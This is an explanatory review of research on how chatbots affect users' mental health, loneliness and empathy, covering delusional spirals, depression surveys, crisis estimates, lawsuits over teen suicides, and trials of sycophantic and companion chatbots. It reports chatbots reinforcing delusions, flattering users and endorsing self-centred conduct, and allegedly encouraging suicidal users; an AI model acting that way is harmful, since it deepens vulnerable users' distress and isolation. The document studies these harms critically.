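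Researchers simulated 300 conversations about an unsettling event at work, with one copy of GPT-4o mini playing a user whose level of paranoia varied and another playing the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This shows that the effect can occur between two language models, but the researchers had told both what sort of character to play, and no person took part.

A sceptic can point out that delusions have long involved the technology of the day. A paper from 1919 described patients with schizophrenia who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them. Someone who becomes convinced that ChatGPT is conscious might otherwise have developed a delusion about the radio. Mania also makes people sleep less, talk more and feel brilliant, so someone may spend all night talking to a chatbot because a manic episode has already begun.

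This objection shows that a chatbot can appear in a delusion without having caused it. But unlike the influencing machine, a chatbot can answer patients and give them new reasons to believe a delusion at any hour. It could turn a passing idea into a fixed belief or prolong an episode, even in someone who would have fallen ill anyway. Dohnány and colleagues report in *Technological folie à deux* that two of them have seen similar patterns among patients with emerging psychosis or mania, though they accept that cause is difficult to infer from anecdotal reports.

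They expect the greatest danger for people who are isolated, who are prone to psychosis and jump to conclusions, or who are afraid of being around others. That is plausible, but the chat logs can't confirm it because they contain no official diagnoses and little about users' lives before they started using the chatbot. People who weren't already ill may also be at risk.

### Depression among daily users

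Researchers can use surveys to look for harm that is less extreme but more common. For *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (2026), Perlis, Gunning and colleagues surveyed 20,847 Americans in spring 2025. They found that 10.3% used AI at least once a day. Among these daily users, 32.0% had at least moderate symptoms of depression, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. After the researchers adjusted for age, income, education and similar differences, daily users' odds of having these symptoms were about 30% higher.

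On the 27-point depression scale, people who used AI once a day scored about one point higher than people who never used it. Those who used it several times a day scored no worse than those who used it once a day, though they would be expected to score worse if each extra hour did harm. The link was not significant among adults under 25, the age group critics worry about most, and was strongest between the ages of 45 and 64. Personal use was associated with more symptoms, but use for work or school was not.

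The survey asked about "artificial intelligence" in general, so a personal user might have been confiding in a chatbot or looking for recipes. *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, separated these uses. How often students used AI overall was not associated with depressive symptoms. Those who used it for chat or companionship had slightly more symptoms, and those who used it to search for information had slightly fewer.

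In both surveys, depression may have come before the AI use. Perlis and colleagues write that their results fit this explanation just as well as the idea that AI makes people depressed, and that both explanations could be wrong.

### How many conversations show a crisis

AI companies can look for signs of distress across far more people than a survey can reach. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had at least 700 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is more than a million people a week.

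Such estimates depend on software that can misclassify messages. In the study of delusional users, two researchers checked every message the language model had labelled as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal labels but only 82 of the 133 violent ones. Mistakes matter more when the thing being counted is rare. Suppose 700 people in a million show signs of psychosis, and a classifier finds all of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others. It will produce about 1,000 false alarms, more than the 700 real cases. Classifiers may also miss people who write about suicide in veiled terms.

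Even a perfect count of users in crisis would not show how many people chatbots had harmed. Among hundreds of millions of people, many would be suicidal or psychotic in any given week even if chatbots did not exist, and some of them confide in whatever is available. The figures are better evidence of how often a chatbot's reply to a person in crisis matters. The researchers chose the 19 chat logs because something had gone wrong, so there is no good reason to assume that the failure rate in those logs holds more widely. If it did, a very large number of people would receive a dangerous reply.

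### Deaths and lawsuits

Two suicides brought the issue to wide attention. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, had been talking to a chatbot on Character.ai before he died. Adam Raine, who was 16, had confided in ChatGPT before his death. Both families sued. In November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI, with allegations that included dependency, delusions and suicide.

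The companies have since changed their products. OpenAI said in August 2025 that ChatGPT would do more to guide people at risk toward help, and Character.AI later announced that it would end open-ended role-play for users under 18. Neither change is an admission that a chatbot caused a death, because a company may have good reason to address a possible danger before anyone has proved that it caused harm.

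A complaint presents one side's account, usually with the most damaging messages, and lawyers bring the cases they think they can win. Still, a complete chat log can show whether the chatbot responded to signs that someone was in danger, whether it suggested outside help, whether it discouraged them from telling their family, and how its replies changed over months. If a chatbot encouraged a suicidal person, that is a serious failure whatever the person would have done otherwise.

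No one can tell from a chat log what would have happened without the chatbot. Suicide usually has several causes, and a young person who spent hours a day with a chatbot may have done so because of troubles that nobody else knew about. Likewise, people who say a chatbot saved their lives might have recovered without it or found help elsewhere. Unlike a researcher, a judge may have to decide whether a company took reasonable care of one user, which doesn't require knowing how many users its product harms.

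To estimate how many users chatbots seriously harm, researchers would need to know how often serious harm occurs among all users and among similar people who don't use chatbots. Psychiatrists' notes are one possible source. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* cites a search of a large collection of such notes that found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have made their condition worse. The paper also recommends that AI companies give independent researchers anonymised records of incidents in which someone was harmed and of borderline cases in which nobody was. Researchers could compare the two groups to learn which warning signs in a conversation come before a crisis and which usually don't lead to one.

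## Whether chatbots reduce human contact or relieve loneliness

Loneliness is the unpleasant feeling of having less company, or less satisfying company, than one wants. A student in a crowded hall of residence can be lonely, while someone who lives alone may not be. A chatbot could therefore ease loneliness without changing how often its user sees other people. It could also replace friends without making the user feel lonely, at least for a while.

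### Relief after a conversation

The best-known evidence of relief comes from De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. They looked at reviews of companion apps and found signs that the apps helped lonely users. Reviews are weak evidence, because people who find an app useless may delete it without reviewing it. But in an experiment, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than anything else in the comparison.

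Hermann, a marketing professor whom Schoenberger quotes, describes this research as rigorous evidence of "momentary relief from loneliness". It first circulated as a 2024 working paper, so it tested older chatbots, and today's may well comfort people more. The research is evidence against any claim that simulated company can't comfort people at all.

### A fellow student or a chatbot named Sam

In a two-week trial, Ruo-Ning Li's team tested whether such relief lasts by comparing a supportive chatbot with a fellow student and with a journal. Li told UBC News that the team had thought the chatbot might help as much as a random first-year student, but only texting a person reduced loneliness.

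According to Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, the researchers instructed the chatbot, which they named Sam, to listen, validate feelings and express care. Students exchanged eight to ten messages a day with Sam or with their human partner. Sam's messages showed more empathy than the human ones, and students' bad moods eased right after a chat with Sam, as they did after texting a person. Even so, chatting with Sam did not reduce students' loneliness.

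Li and her colleagues suspect that people need to give comfort as well as receive it, and students showed far less empathy towards the chatbot, Sam, than towards a fellow student. A fellow student can also invite someone to a study group. A third of the students who texted a person exchanged contact details at the end, while very few of those who texted Sam kept talking to it.

The human partners had some advantages. They had met briefly in person before texting, and both were new to the same university. Most of the students were not very lonely at the start, so there was little loneliness to relieve, although texting a person did relieve some.

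### Three weeks of Replika

The three-week Replika trial, Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, also found no overall effect on loneliness. Among the 155 people who finished, Replika users and word-game players did not differ significantly in social health either. This measure covered their sense of belonging and their satisfaction with their social activities. A trial this small could have missed modest effects.

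The groups did differ in how much people wanted company. On a five-point scale, Replika users averaged 1.95 after a week and the word-game players 1.46. The difference was similar after two weeks but had gone by the third. Zohar and colleagues worry that companion chatbots remove the loneliness that pushes people to seek each other out, but this result tentatively suggests the opposite. The effect may not be beneficial, since a chatbot could make people want company without satisfying that wish. Wanting company was also only one of several outcomes measured.

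Guingrich and Graziano then used a mediation analysis to look for a mechanism. This kind of analysis tests whether two things go together because both are linked to a third. People who most wanted company on the first day attributed more human traits to Replika, and those who attributed more human traits to it also reported a bigger effect on their relationships with family and friends. In the abstract, Guingrich and Graziano call this a possible cause for concern.

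However, these links are correlations, because people were randomly assigned to use Replika but not to see it as human. An enthusiastic person may both credit Replika with a mind and say that it changed their life. Some people even attributed a mind to the word games, and they also tended to report that the games affected their relationships more. The measure of impact also didn't distinguish good effects from bad ones. When Guingrich and Graziano separated the two, people who saw Replika as more human reported more positive effects, but their social health scores were neither better nor worse than other people's.

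Larger trials that compared chatbots only with one another have also found little effect. Fang and colleagues found that assigning people to different voices or topics had no significant effect on loneliness or socialising, and Kirk and colleagues found that a warmer chatbot had no significant effect on social health.

### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues ran their deactivation experiment from May to July 2026. Of the 625 participants, 84% named productivity as their most frequent use of ChatGPT. The researchers wanted to know whether even such practical use replaces time or exchanges with other people, an effect called displacement.

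The table shows how the group that gave up AI for 14 days changed compared with the group that gave it up for one day. Effects are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of giving up AI for two weeks |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 |
| Loneliness two weeks later | −0.16 |
| Feeling supported by others | +0.10 |
| Frequency of in-person interaction | +0.18 |
| Interactions each day, from daily surveys | +0.15 |
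| Time spent socialising each day | +0.13, not significant |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14, not significant |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05, not significant |
| Mood and general well-being | No significant effect |

These effects are small. With a difference of 0.10, a random person who had given up AI for two weeks would be less lonely than a random person from the other group about 53% of the time. People who gave up AI did not spend significantly more time socialising on average over the two weeks, although the abstract reports that they socialised more. The difference between the groups did grow significantly as the days passed.

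About 42% of the comments from participants who had gone two weeks without AI described better social interactions, and another 42% described little or no change. Some participants had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas, which fits the idea that AI use displaces human contact, but only 7.7% of the comments mentioned asking people for things they would otherwise have asked AI. Slightly more (9.2%) mentioned more free time or fewer distractions.

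The effect on loneliness was a third of the size that Zhao and colleagues had planned to detect, and the unequal dropout could have distorted it. The effect is less likely to have come from participants guessing the study's aim and trying to please the researchers, because they would probably have reported better moods too, and they did not. Nearly a fifth of those who completed the two weeks broke the study's rules at some point, which would tend to make the estimated effects too small.

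The follow-up result is harder to explain. Participants who had given up AI for longer were still less lonely, even though ChatGPT records by then showed no significant difference in use. If AI had been displacing contact with other people, loneliness should have risen again once participants went back to it. Perhaps they had revived friendships or got used to asking people for help. The result may also reflect who answered the last survey, which 76% of the two-week group completed, compared with 66% of the one-day group.

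Displacement also predicts that the heaviest users would gain the most from stopping, but daily time spent on AI made no difference to how much people gained. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did gain more, and Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because AI had become more deeply embedded in their routines. That is possible, but if displacement were the cause, people who used AI more each day should probably have gained more too.

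Even if the effect is real, it may have little to do with simulated care. Someone without ChatGPT might ring her mother to ask how long to roast a chicken and end up talking for 20 minutes. A cookery book or a search engine could replace that call too. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that earlier technologies also let people do things without help, but argue that AI does this for far more tasks. Turkle worries about people who talk to a chatbot about their troubles, and this experiment can't separate the effects of those conversations from the effects of asking for recipes or help with spreadsheets.

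### Flattery and satisfaction with other people

In a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues with 1,364 participants, people who discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world interactions than those who used a neutral one (d = 0.20). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people (d = −0.03), felt about equally well understood by them (d = −0.08, not significant), and scored about the same on intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one might be wrong (d = 0.01).

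Participants still preferred to get advice from friends and family, but the sycophantic chatbot weakened that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. This might eventually lead them to see less of their friends, but the trial was too short to find out.

One explanation for the lower satisfaction is that the chatbot had raised people's expectations. In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people discuss a personal problem with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot and then imagine discussing it with someone close to them. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26).

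In the three-week trial, people who used the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the chatbot. Among those who used the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points. In a mediation analysis, the smaller gap accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. The researchers took this as a sign that people had begun to judge their friends by the chatbot's standard.

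That analysis is less convincing than it looks. The gap is the rating for friends minus the rating for the chatbot, so it shrinks when people feel better understood by the chatbot, but also when they feel less understood by their friends. People who feel misunderstood by their friends are likely to be dissatisfied with seeing them, whether or not they use a chatbot. The chatbot rating alone did not explain the drop, so much of the statistical link may come from how people felt about their friends.

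The sycophantic chatbot's users may also have had worse conversations with their friends, because it gave more self-centred advice than the others and they were keener to act on it. If the woman who stormed out of the birthday dinner rings her sister believing that she has nothing to apologize for, the call may well be unsatisfying. She would then rate it lower because it went badly, even if her expectations hadn't risen. To tell whether worse calls or higher expectations explain the lower ratings, researchers would need to ask the sister how the call went.

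### A year of chatbot use

Panel studies provide evidence over longer periods. Folk and Dunn surveyed people every four months. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people answered at least one of the four surveys and 979 answered all of them. Between 26% and 30% used chatbots socially at any one time. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later.

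Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and similar in size. He also cautioned against calling the pattern a spiral, since something else in people's lives may have changed. The researchers asked about break-ups, and people who had been through one felt less socially connected four months later but did not use chatbots more, so break-ups probably don't explain the link. Smaller troubles, such as a feud at work, could still explain it.

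Dunn argues that feelings of isolation change more easily than a settled sense of being connected to others, which would explain why chatbot use predicted a change only in feelings of isolation. This is reasonable, but such explanations are easy to find once the results are known, and Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory.

For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users once. Overall, people who used the chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being. But the 12% who said companionship was their main reason for using them scored about half a standard deviation lower on well-being than the rest, and the difference was larger among people who confided more in the chatbots. People with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship.

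Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) presents this as evidence that opening up to chatbots made some people feel worse, but a single survey can't show that.

In their other study, a year-long panel, Zhang and colleagues distinguished whether chatbot use was linked to well-being directly or through other factors. The direct link was close to zero. After the researchers adjusted for well-being at the start and chatbot use at the end, people who had used chatbots more intensively at the start had well-being 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later, a difference that was not statistically significant.

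Chatbot use was indirectly linked to lower well-being through less time spent with other people. At the second survey, people who used chatbots one standard deviation more intensively than average spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. Each additional standard deviation of in-person time was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives an indirect link of −0.02, which is statistically significant but tiny.

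The figures do not support the abstract's claim that lower in-person contact "mainly" explained the link between sustained chatbot use and lower well-being. After the researchers accounted for contact, a link of −0.06 remained. It was not statistically significant, but it was about three times as large as the indirect link through contact. The panel data also cannot show whether heavy use or a lack of company came first.

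### Feeling better tonight and lonelier next month

A chatbot can relieve loneliness after each chat and still make someone lonelier over months. Suppose a man rates his loneliness every evening from 0 to 10. Talking to a chatbot lowers it by two points, but only until he goes to bed. Seeing a friend on Saturday lowers it by one point for the following week. If the nightly chats lead him to stop seeing the friend, he will still feel better after every chat, but he will start each evening one point lonelier than before. Questions right after a chat would show that the chatbot helps, while a survey every four months would show that he has become lonelier.

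The only harm in this example is that he loses the Saturdays with his friend. The chats would be a pure gain if he had no friend to see, and he would get both benefits if he kept seeing his friend.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn similarly says she would not object to a starving person eating crisps or to someone deprived of company using a chatbot, but she warns against letting crisps or chatbots replace something better.

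Li's trial provides good evidence for part of this pattern. Students felt better after talking to Sam, but after two weeks they were neither more nor less lonely than those who had kept a journal. The evidence that relief can give way to greater loneliness comes from Folk and Dunn's panel, which can't establish cause, and indirectly from Zhao and colleagues' experiment, in which people mostly used AI for something other than comfort.

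### Displacement or raised expectations

Chatbots could make people lonelier by displacing human contact, so that people see less of each other. They could also raise people's expectations of company. People would then see their friends as often but enjoy it less, because friends interrupt, forget things and disagree.

Zhao and colleagues' results fit displacement better, since people who gave up AI had more contact with others. Ibrahim and colleagues' results fit raised expectations better, since satisfaction fell while time with others stayed the same. But neither trial was well suited to detecting the other effect. The participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial had only twelve conversations in three weeks, which left plenty of time for friends. Those in Zhao and colleagues' trial mostly asked ChatGPT for practical help, so they had little reason to compare its sympathy with a friend's.

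The two explanations may also overlap. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, greater satisfaction with social contact seemed to account for about twice as much of the fall in loneliness as extra time socialising. This analysis was exploratory, and people may have enjoyed company more because they spent less time looking at screens, as some of them wrote. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, people who felt they had already talked about a problem enough might not ring a friend about it, so a satisfying conversation could itself lead to displacement.

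The distinction affects what companies could do. If flattery raises expectations, a less flattering chatbot should do less harm, as the design view predicts. But if people stop asking each other for help because a chatbot is quicker, making it more honest won't change that, and making it more useful may worsen the problem. Zhao and colleagues want developers to build assistants that help people work together, and to judge these assistants partly by how they affect human contact.

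People were already talking less before chatbots became popular, so a general decline in conversation can't settle whether chatbots reduce human contact. The psychologist Valeria Pfeifer analyzed sound recordings from more than 2,000 people and estimated that the number of words people spoke each day fell by 28% between 2005 and 2019, according to the Association for Psychological Science. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Pfeifer thinks technology drove much of the decline, partly because people now type what they used to say.

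Chatbots can also encourage people to talk to each other. In an experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science, Maheshka, Folk and Dunn asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the rest talked to an AI about something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. This counts against Turkle's claim that the chatbot becomes an end in itself for people who rehearse with it.

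It is also some evidence against the idea that chatbots raise people's expectations of each other. Preparing with a chatbot did not affect how people rated the real conversation, even though chatbots are often more supportive than the real person turns out to be. Dunn thinks the main benefit was working out how to begin. However, one rehearsal may be too little to change anyone's expectations, and these people were preparing for a particular conversation, unlike someone who talks to a companion chatbot every night.

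### People with nobody to ring

Defenders make their strongest case for people who would otherwise be alone, but researchers have hardly tested it. Few of the students in Li's trial were very lonely. When participants in Zhao and colleagues' study lost access to ChatGPT, enough of them had relatives and colleagues to turn to that the average rose. Dunn says nobody yet knows whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people.

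The available evidence gives defenders little support. If chatbots made up for a lack of friends, having few friends should harm people less when they use chatbots for companionship. In the survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, people with small social networks had lower well-being, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found no evidence that companionship use weakened or strengthened this link. But everyone in the survey used Character.AI, so the survey can't show how the loneliest users would have felt without the chatbots.

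A useful trial would recruit isolated people, such as housebound widows and widowers, and randomly offer some of them a chatbot. It would also have to last long enough for the novelty to wear off.

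## Whether talking to chatbots weakens empathy

Turkle's most serious prediction is that people who confide in chatbots will gradually lose the ability to empathize with one another. Researchers have hardly tested this, and no long trial or panel study has measured whether chatbot use changes adults' or children's empathy for others. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* reports on the three-week Replika trial. The trial had the right design for a first attempt, but the paper lists scales for loneliness, social health, self-esteem and self-rated social competence, and none for empathy.

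Some studies that seem relevant don't measure whether talking to chatbots weakens empathy. *AI Empathy as a Human Disposition in Generative AI Interaction* presents a questionnaire on people's empathic responses while they use AI, but calls it preliminary, and the answers did not group into the six subscales its designers intended. *Emotional Intelligence and Adolescents’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* surveyed teenagers and parents in southern Italy only once, so it can't show whether AI use changed anyone. For younger children, the review *Artificial intelligence interaction is not equivalent to social interaction* warns of "pseudo-social relationships" with chatbots. It relies partly on research in which children attributed intentions and human qualities to voice assistants. Those findings are a reason to study children's empathy, but they don't measure it.

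What remains is short experiments, most of which test one way in which chatbots might weaken or strengthen empathy.

### After one flattering conversation

In the most direct test, a supplementary study with 1,099 participants, Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. They suspected that discussing a quarrel with a sycophantic chatbot might give people a worse opinion of the other person, which could explain why its users were less satisfied with their social lives. After a single conversation, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than those who had used the neutral one, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

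If about half the participants used each chatbot, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of roughly 0.17 standard deviations. A large immediate effect is therefore unlikely, though a small one could have gone undetected. Flattery may also weaken empathy slowly. The woman who shouted at her sister might still see her sister's side after one evening with a flattering chatbot, but might no longer do so after a month of being told she was right.

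The three-week trial provides only very weak evidence of this. Users of the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves more favourably relative to particular people in their lives than users of the neutral one did, but the difference was small (d = 0.11) and not statistically significant. Flattery can also make people less willing to apologize, but someone may refuse to apologize and still understand how the other person feels.

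### A listener with no needs

People who confide in a chatbot instead of a friend may get less practice at noticing when someone else is having a bad day, because chatbots don't have bad days.

People respond with empathy when a chatbot acts as if it has feelings. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025), participants reported more affective empathy towards a chatbot that expressed a lot of emotion than towards one that expressed little (4.77 compared with 3.26, or about one standard deviation). But this is an odd way to practise empathy, because a chatbot will answer just as warmly the next day if you ignore the feelings it expresses, whereas a sister may stop ringing.

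A trial with trainee counsellors suggests that feedback affects how much empathy people show after practising with a chatbot. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) had 94 novices practise on patients played by a language model. Half also received written feedback from another model, which pointed out missed chances to show empathy and suggested better replies. Software then estimated the share of each trainee's messages that showed strong empathy. This share fell by 9.6 percentage points among those who practised without feedback (d = −0.52) and rose by 5.4 points among those with feedback, though that rise alone was not significant. The difference between the groups was large (d = 0.72).

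Louie and colleagues trace the decline to how the simulated patients behaved. The patients reacted sceptically to advice, and both groups learned to give unsuitable advice less often. But the patients reacted no differently to empathic messages than to cold ones, so trainees without feedback had no sign that empathy helped. These trainees still became more confident in their listening skills.

This is the best available evidence that an unresponsive partner can discourage empathy. But it comes from a single 75-minute session, and the trainees may have shown less empathy only because it had no effect on this partner. They might have been as kind as ever to a real patient an hour later. The trainees were also trying to help someone, whereas people who confide in a chatbot usually want help themselves.

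### Giving orders

People tell chatbots what to do, interrupt them and leave without saying goodbye. Since the first voice assistants came out, parents have worried that children who order a machine around will start to treat people the same way.

In 2021 Alexis Hiniker and colleagues at the University of Washington tested whether children carry habits from talking to machines over to people. They had 22 children talk to an animated character that taught them to say "bungo" whenever it spoke too slowly. Most of the children later tried the word on a parent, but few used it on a researcher who slowed down in the same way. Even young children seem to distinguish between a machine, a parent who will play along and an adult they hardly know. But a nonsense word learned in one sitting is a weak test, and rudeness practised every day for years might be more likely to carry over.

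Adults are used to switching manners, since most people speak differently to a dog, a boss and a satnav. To test whether giving a chatbot orders affects how people treat each other, researchers could ask some participants to address it politely and others to give it curt orders for several weeks. Colleagues who don't know which group a participant was in would then rate how considerate that participant is.

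### Machines that seem more human

Chatbots might also weaken empathy by changing what people think a human being is. Kim and McGill (2024) argue in *AI-induced dehumanization* that when a machine seems to have feelings, people see it as more like a human, and then see humans as somewhat more like the machine. They tested this in five experiments. The table gives the result for the more emotional AI first.

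| Participants | What they saw | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | A robot dancing, or the same robot doing parkour | Support for feeding workers meal-replacement shakes, housing them in tiny capsules and tracking their movements (1 to 7) | 3.04 and 2.64 |
| 451 | The same videos | Seeing people in general as, for example, cold and mechanical (1 to 7) | 3.32 and 2.99 |
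| 651 | A description of an AI therapist, or of a program that summarises surveys | The same scale | 3.12 and 2.86 |
| 280 | An article that described AI as able to "feel" emotions, or as unable to | Choosing an Amazon gift card over a Costco one after reading about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses | 65% and 52% |
| 331 | A customer service program that adapts to callers' emotions, or one that summarises their details | Giving a $0.25 bonus to a mental health fund for service staff | 37% and 50% |

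In the gift card experiment, participants also rated AI and an average person on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a fully developed human). Those who read that AI could feel rated AI at 41 instead of 27 and the average person at 78 instead of 83, so the gap between the two was 37 points instead of 56.

Two variations support this explanation. In the experiment with 451 people, some participants read that the robot could also see infrared and X-rays. For them, the dancing robot made people in general seem more human, presumably because it no longer seemed comparable to a person. An AI that was very good at medical diagnosis but showed no emotional skill had no significant effect on how people saw one another. On this evidence, machines that seem to feel, as companion chatbots are built to do, lower people's regard for humans more than machines that are only clever.

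The results all point the same way, and Kim and McGill registered their plans in advance, but most of the effects were small and some have other explanations. An article that praises AI may make readers fonder of technology companies, including Amazon, without lowering their opinion of warehouse workers. That can't explain why people gave less to service staff, or the result of a further experiment in Kim and McGill's *Methodological Details Appendix*. The 844 participants read about a shopping website and said how much of a possible $50 reward they would give to a housing charity. When the site used AI, a chatty mascot with eyes and limbs cut the average amount from about $17 to $13. On a site without AI, the mascot made no significant difference.

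Participants in these experiments watched a video or read a description instead of talking to an AI, and they answered questions minutes later. The effect might fade within hours or grow with daily use. People may also think less of humans in general without feeling less for their own sister. *Blurring the Boundary between Consumers and Consumption Objects* reports that people who readily attribute human traits to objects also tend to dehumanize others, and that both tendencies are linked to using humanlike devices. This fits Kim and McGill's theory, but it is only a correlation. The Replika trial gives some reason for doubt, because participants who saw the chatbot as more human did not end up with worse social health.

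In August 2026, *Alarming Study Suggests That Using AI Is Turning Humans More Robotic* (Tangermann, 2026) described a related idea from a paper in *AI & Society* about customer service chatbots. The paper proposes that customers learn to phrase requests in ways a machine handles well, and gradually come to feel most competent when they suit its pace and logic. It calls this "robotoid humanness". But this is a theory that the researchers have not yet tested. People do speak in clipped phrases to automated phone lines, but most seem to stop when a person picks up.

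### Practising empathy with a chatbot

The same technology can help people express empathy. In a 2023 trial by Ashish Sharma and colleagues, 300 volunteers on a mental health platform wrote replies, some with suggestions from an AI program built before ChatGPT. Replies written with the suggestions scored about 20% higher for empathy than those written without them. The gain was about 39% among volunteers who said they found it hard to give support.

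A newer trial used AI as a coach instead. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) asked 968 Americans to comfort a chatbot that played someone in trouble, such as a person who had lost a job or a parent. Each participant had three four-minute conversations. Between conversations, some received comments from an AI coach, some watched two videos totalling about a minute and a half, some got both and some got neither.

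Compared with no training, the coach raised participants' scores for expressed empathy by 0.98 standard deviations, the videos by 0.55 and the two together by 1.26. Coached participants asked more about the other person's experience, acknowledged feelings more often and gave less unwanted advice. Only about 1% of their conversations repeated a whole phrase the coach had recommended, although about a quarter reused a fragment such as "it sounds like".

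Practising repeatedly without coaching made little difference. Only 2.9% of the untrained group clearly improved and 1.6% clearly got worse, so practice on a chatbot doesn't always reduce empathy as it did among Louie and colleagues' trainees. The results may differ because Kumar and colleagues told their simulated people to behave like someone who wants to feel heard, while Louie and colleagues' simulated patients were deliberately difficult.

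The coach's effect is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-4o played the person in trouble, coached the participants and scored their replies. Kumar and colleagues therefore asked 150 people which of two conversations would make someone feel more heard. These people generally preferred the conversations that GPT-4o had scored higher. The paper estimates that people would prefer a coached reply about two-thirds of the time, but in its own statistical model, the gain in score from coaching corresponds to about 58%.

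Participants learned to express empathy, which is not the same as understanding or caring more. People's ratings of their own empathy explained at most 0.4% of the differences in their scores. After their conversations, 87% thought they had shown understanding well, but the model's assessment supported this in only 9% of cases. Kumar and colleagues conclude that many people feel sympathy but don't know how to show it. If so, coaching could greatly help people who care but express it awkwardly, though it could also help swindlers sound sincere.

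The evidence for other training programs is weaker. *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025) describes SimPatient, in which counsellors practise on simulated patients with alcohol problems. Students and professionals felt more capable afterwards. But the trainees in Louie and colleagues' study gained confidence while their empathy declined, so feeling more capable is weak evidence of improved skill.

### Seeing a parent's side

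Outside training programs, people ask chatbots what a partner or parent might be thinking. For *From Content to Strategy*, Wan and Hwang (2026) interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked AI how to handle such relationships. One participant, who is blind, thought his parents saw him as a burden after they refused to let him go to his grandfather's funeral. The AI suggested that they feared the grief would overwhelm him and that he would be unsafe in a crowd. He became more willing to talk to them and felt that this brought the family closer.

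This is the kind of perspective-taking that critics expect chatbots to weaken. But the AI's charitable account of what his parents were thinking was a guess, and he could check it only by talking to them, which he did. Someone who accepted such a guess without asking might feel more empathic and still be wrong. A charitable guess can also excuse a relative who is being unkind, and a few participants worried that AI's tendency to avoid conflict hid deeper problems.

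About half of the participants said AI had done little or nothing for their relationships. Many also trusted it because they considered it neutral and thought their friends always took their side. That trust may be misplaced, because chatbots often endorse users' conduct. Wan and Hwang recruited people who already used AI in this way and didn't interview their parents or partners. Their study can therefore show that chatbots sometimes help people see another side, but not how often this happens or whether the parents and partners agree.

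### Whether the gains last

The volunteers in Sharma and colleagues' study could see the suggestions as they wrote, so it is unclear what they learned. Louie and colleagues cite research in which people came to rely too heavily on such live suggestions and sometimes did worse once they lost them.

Coaching between conversations looks more promising, because people have to write the next reply themselves. Participants in Kumar and colleagues' experiment improved in later conversations where they had no help, but those conversations were also with a chatbot, and the whole experiment took about 20 minutes. Nobody has shown that such training makes people more empathic towards friends or relatives months later.

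Some of Wan and Hwang's participants said they had learned from the chatbot and could now manage similar situations alone. One had copied the structure of its replies, acknowledging the other person's good intentions before giving her own view. Those who found AI helpful also tended to use it less over time. One would expect their use to increase if they were relying on it to empathize for them, although some had cut down because they feared becoming dependent. Others worried that their new tact wasn't really theirs. Researchers could test whether chatbots weaken empathy by asking users' partners to rate them before they start using AI, while they use it and several months after they stop.

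### The empathy decline before chatbots

Many people already believe that technology has made young people less empathic. The best-known evidence is a 2011 study by the psychologist Sara Konrath and colleagues, which combined 72 samples of American college students, nearly 14,000 people. The students had filled in the Interpersonal Reactivity Index between 1979 and 2009. Average scores for empathic concern and perspective-taking fell over that period, mostly after 2000. Turkle cited the fall in *Reclaiming Conversation*, her 2015 book about how phones affect the way people talk to each other.

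Konrath and colleagues later extended the data to 2018 and found that both scores had been rising since about 2008, as smartphones and social media were becoming part of nearly every student's life. If digital technology steadily reduced empathy, the scores should have kept falling.

The recovery removes the main evidence for a general decline that critics could expect chatbots to continue. It doesn't prove that phones are harmless, because scores might have risen faster without them. It also shows the risk of inferring causes from trends, since technology had seemed to explain the fall very well until the later figures came in. Both the fall and the recovery rest on students' descriptions of themselves, which are a poor guide to how well people understand others. Students in 2005 may have been just as kind as their parents but less inclined to call themselves soft-hearted.

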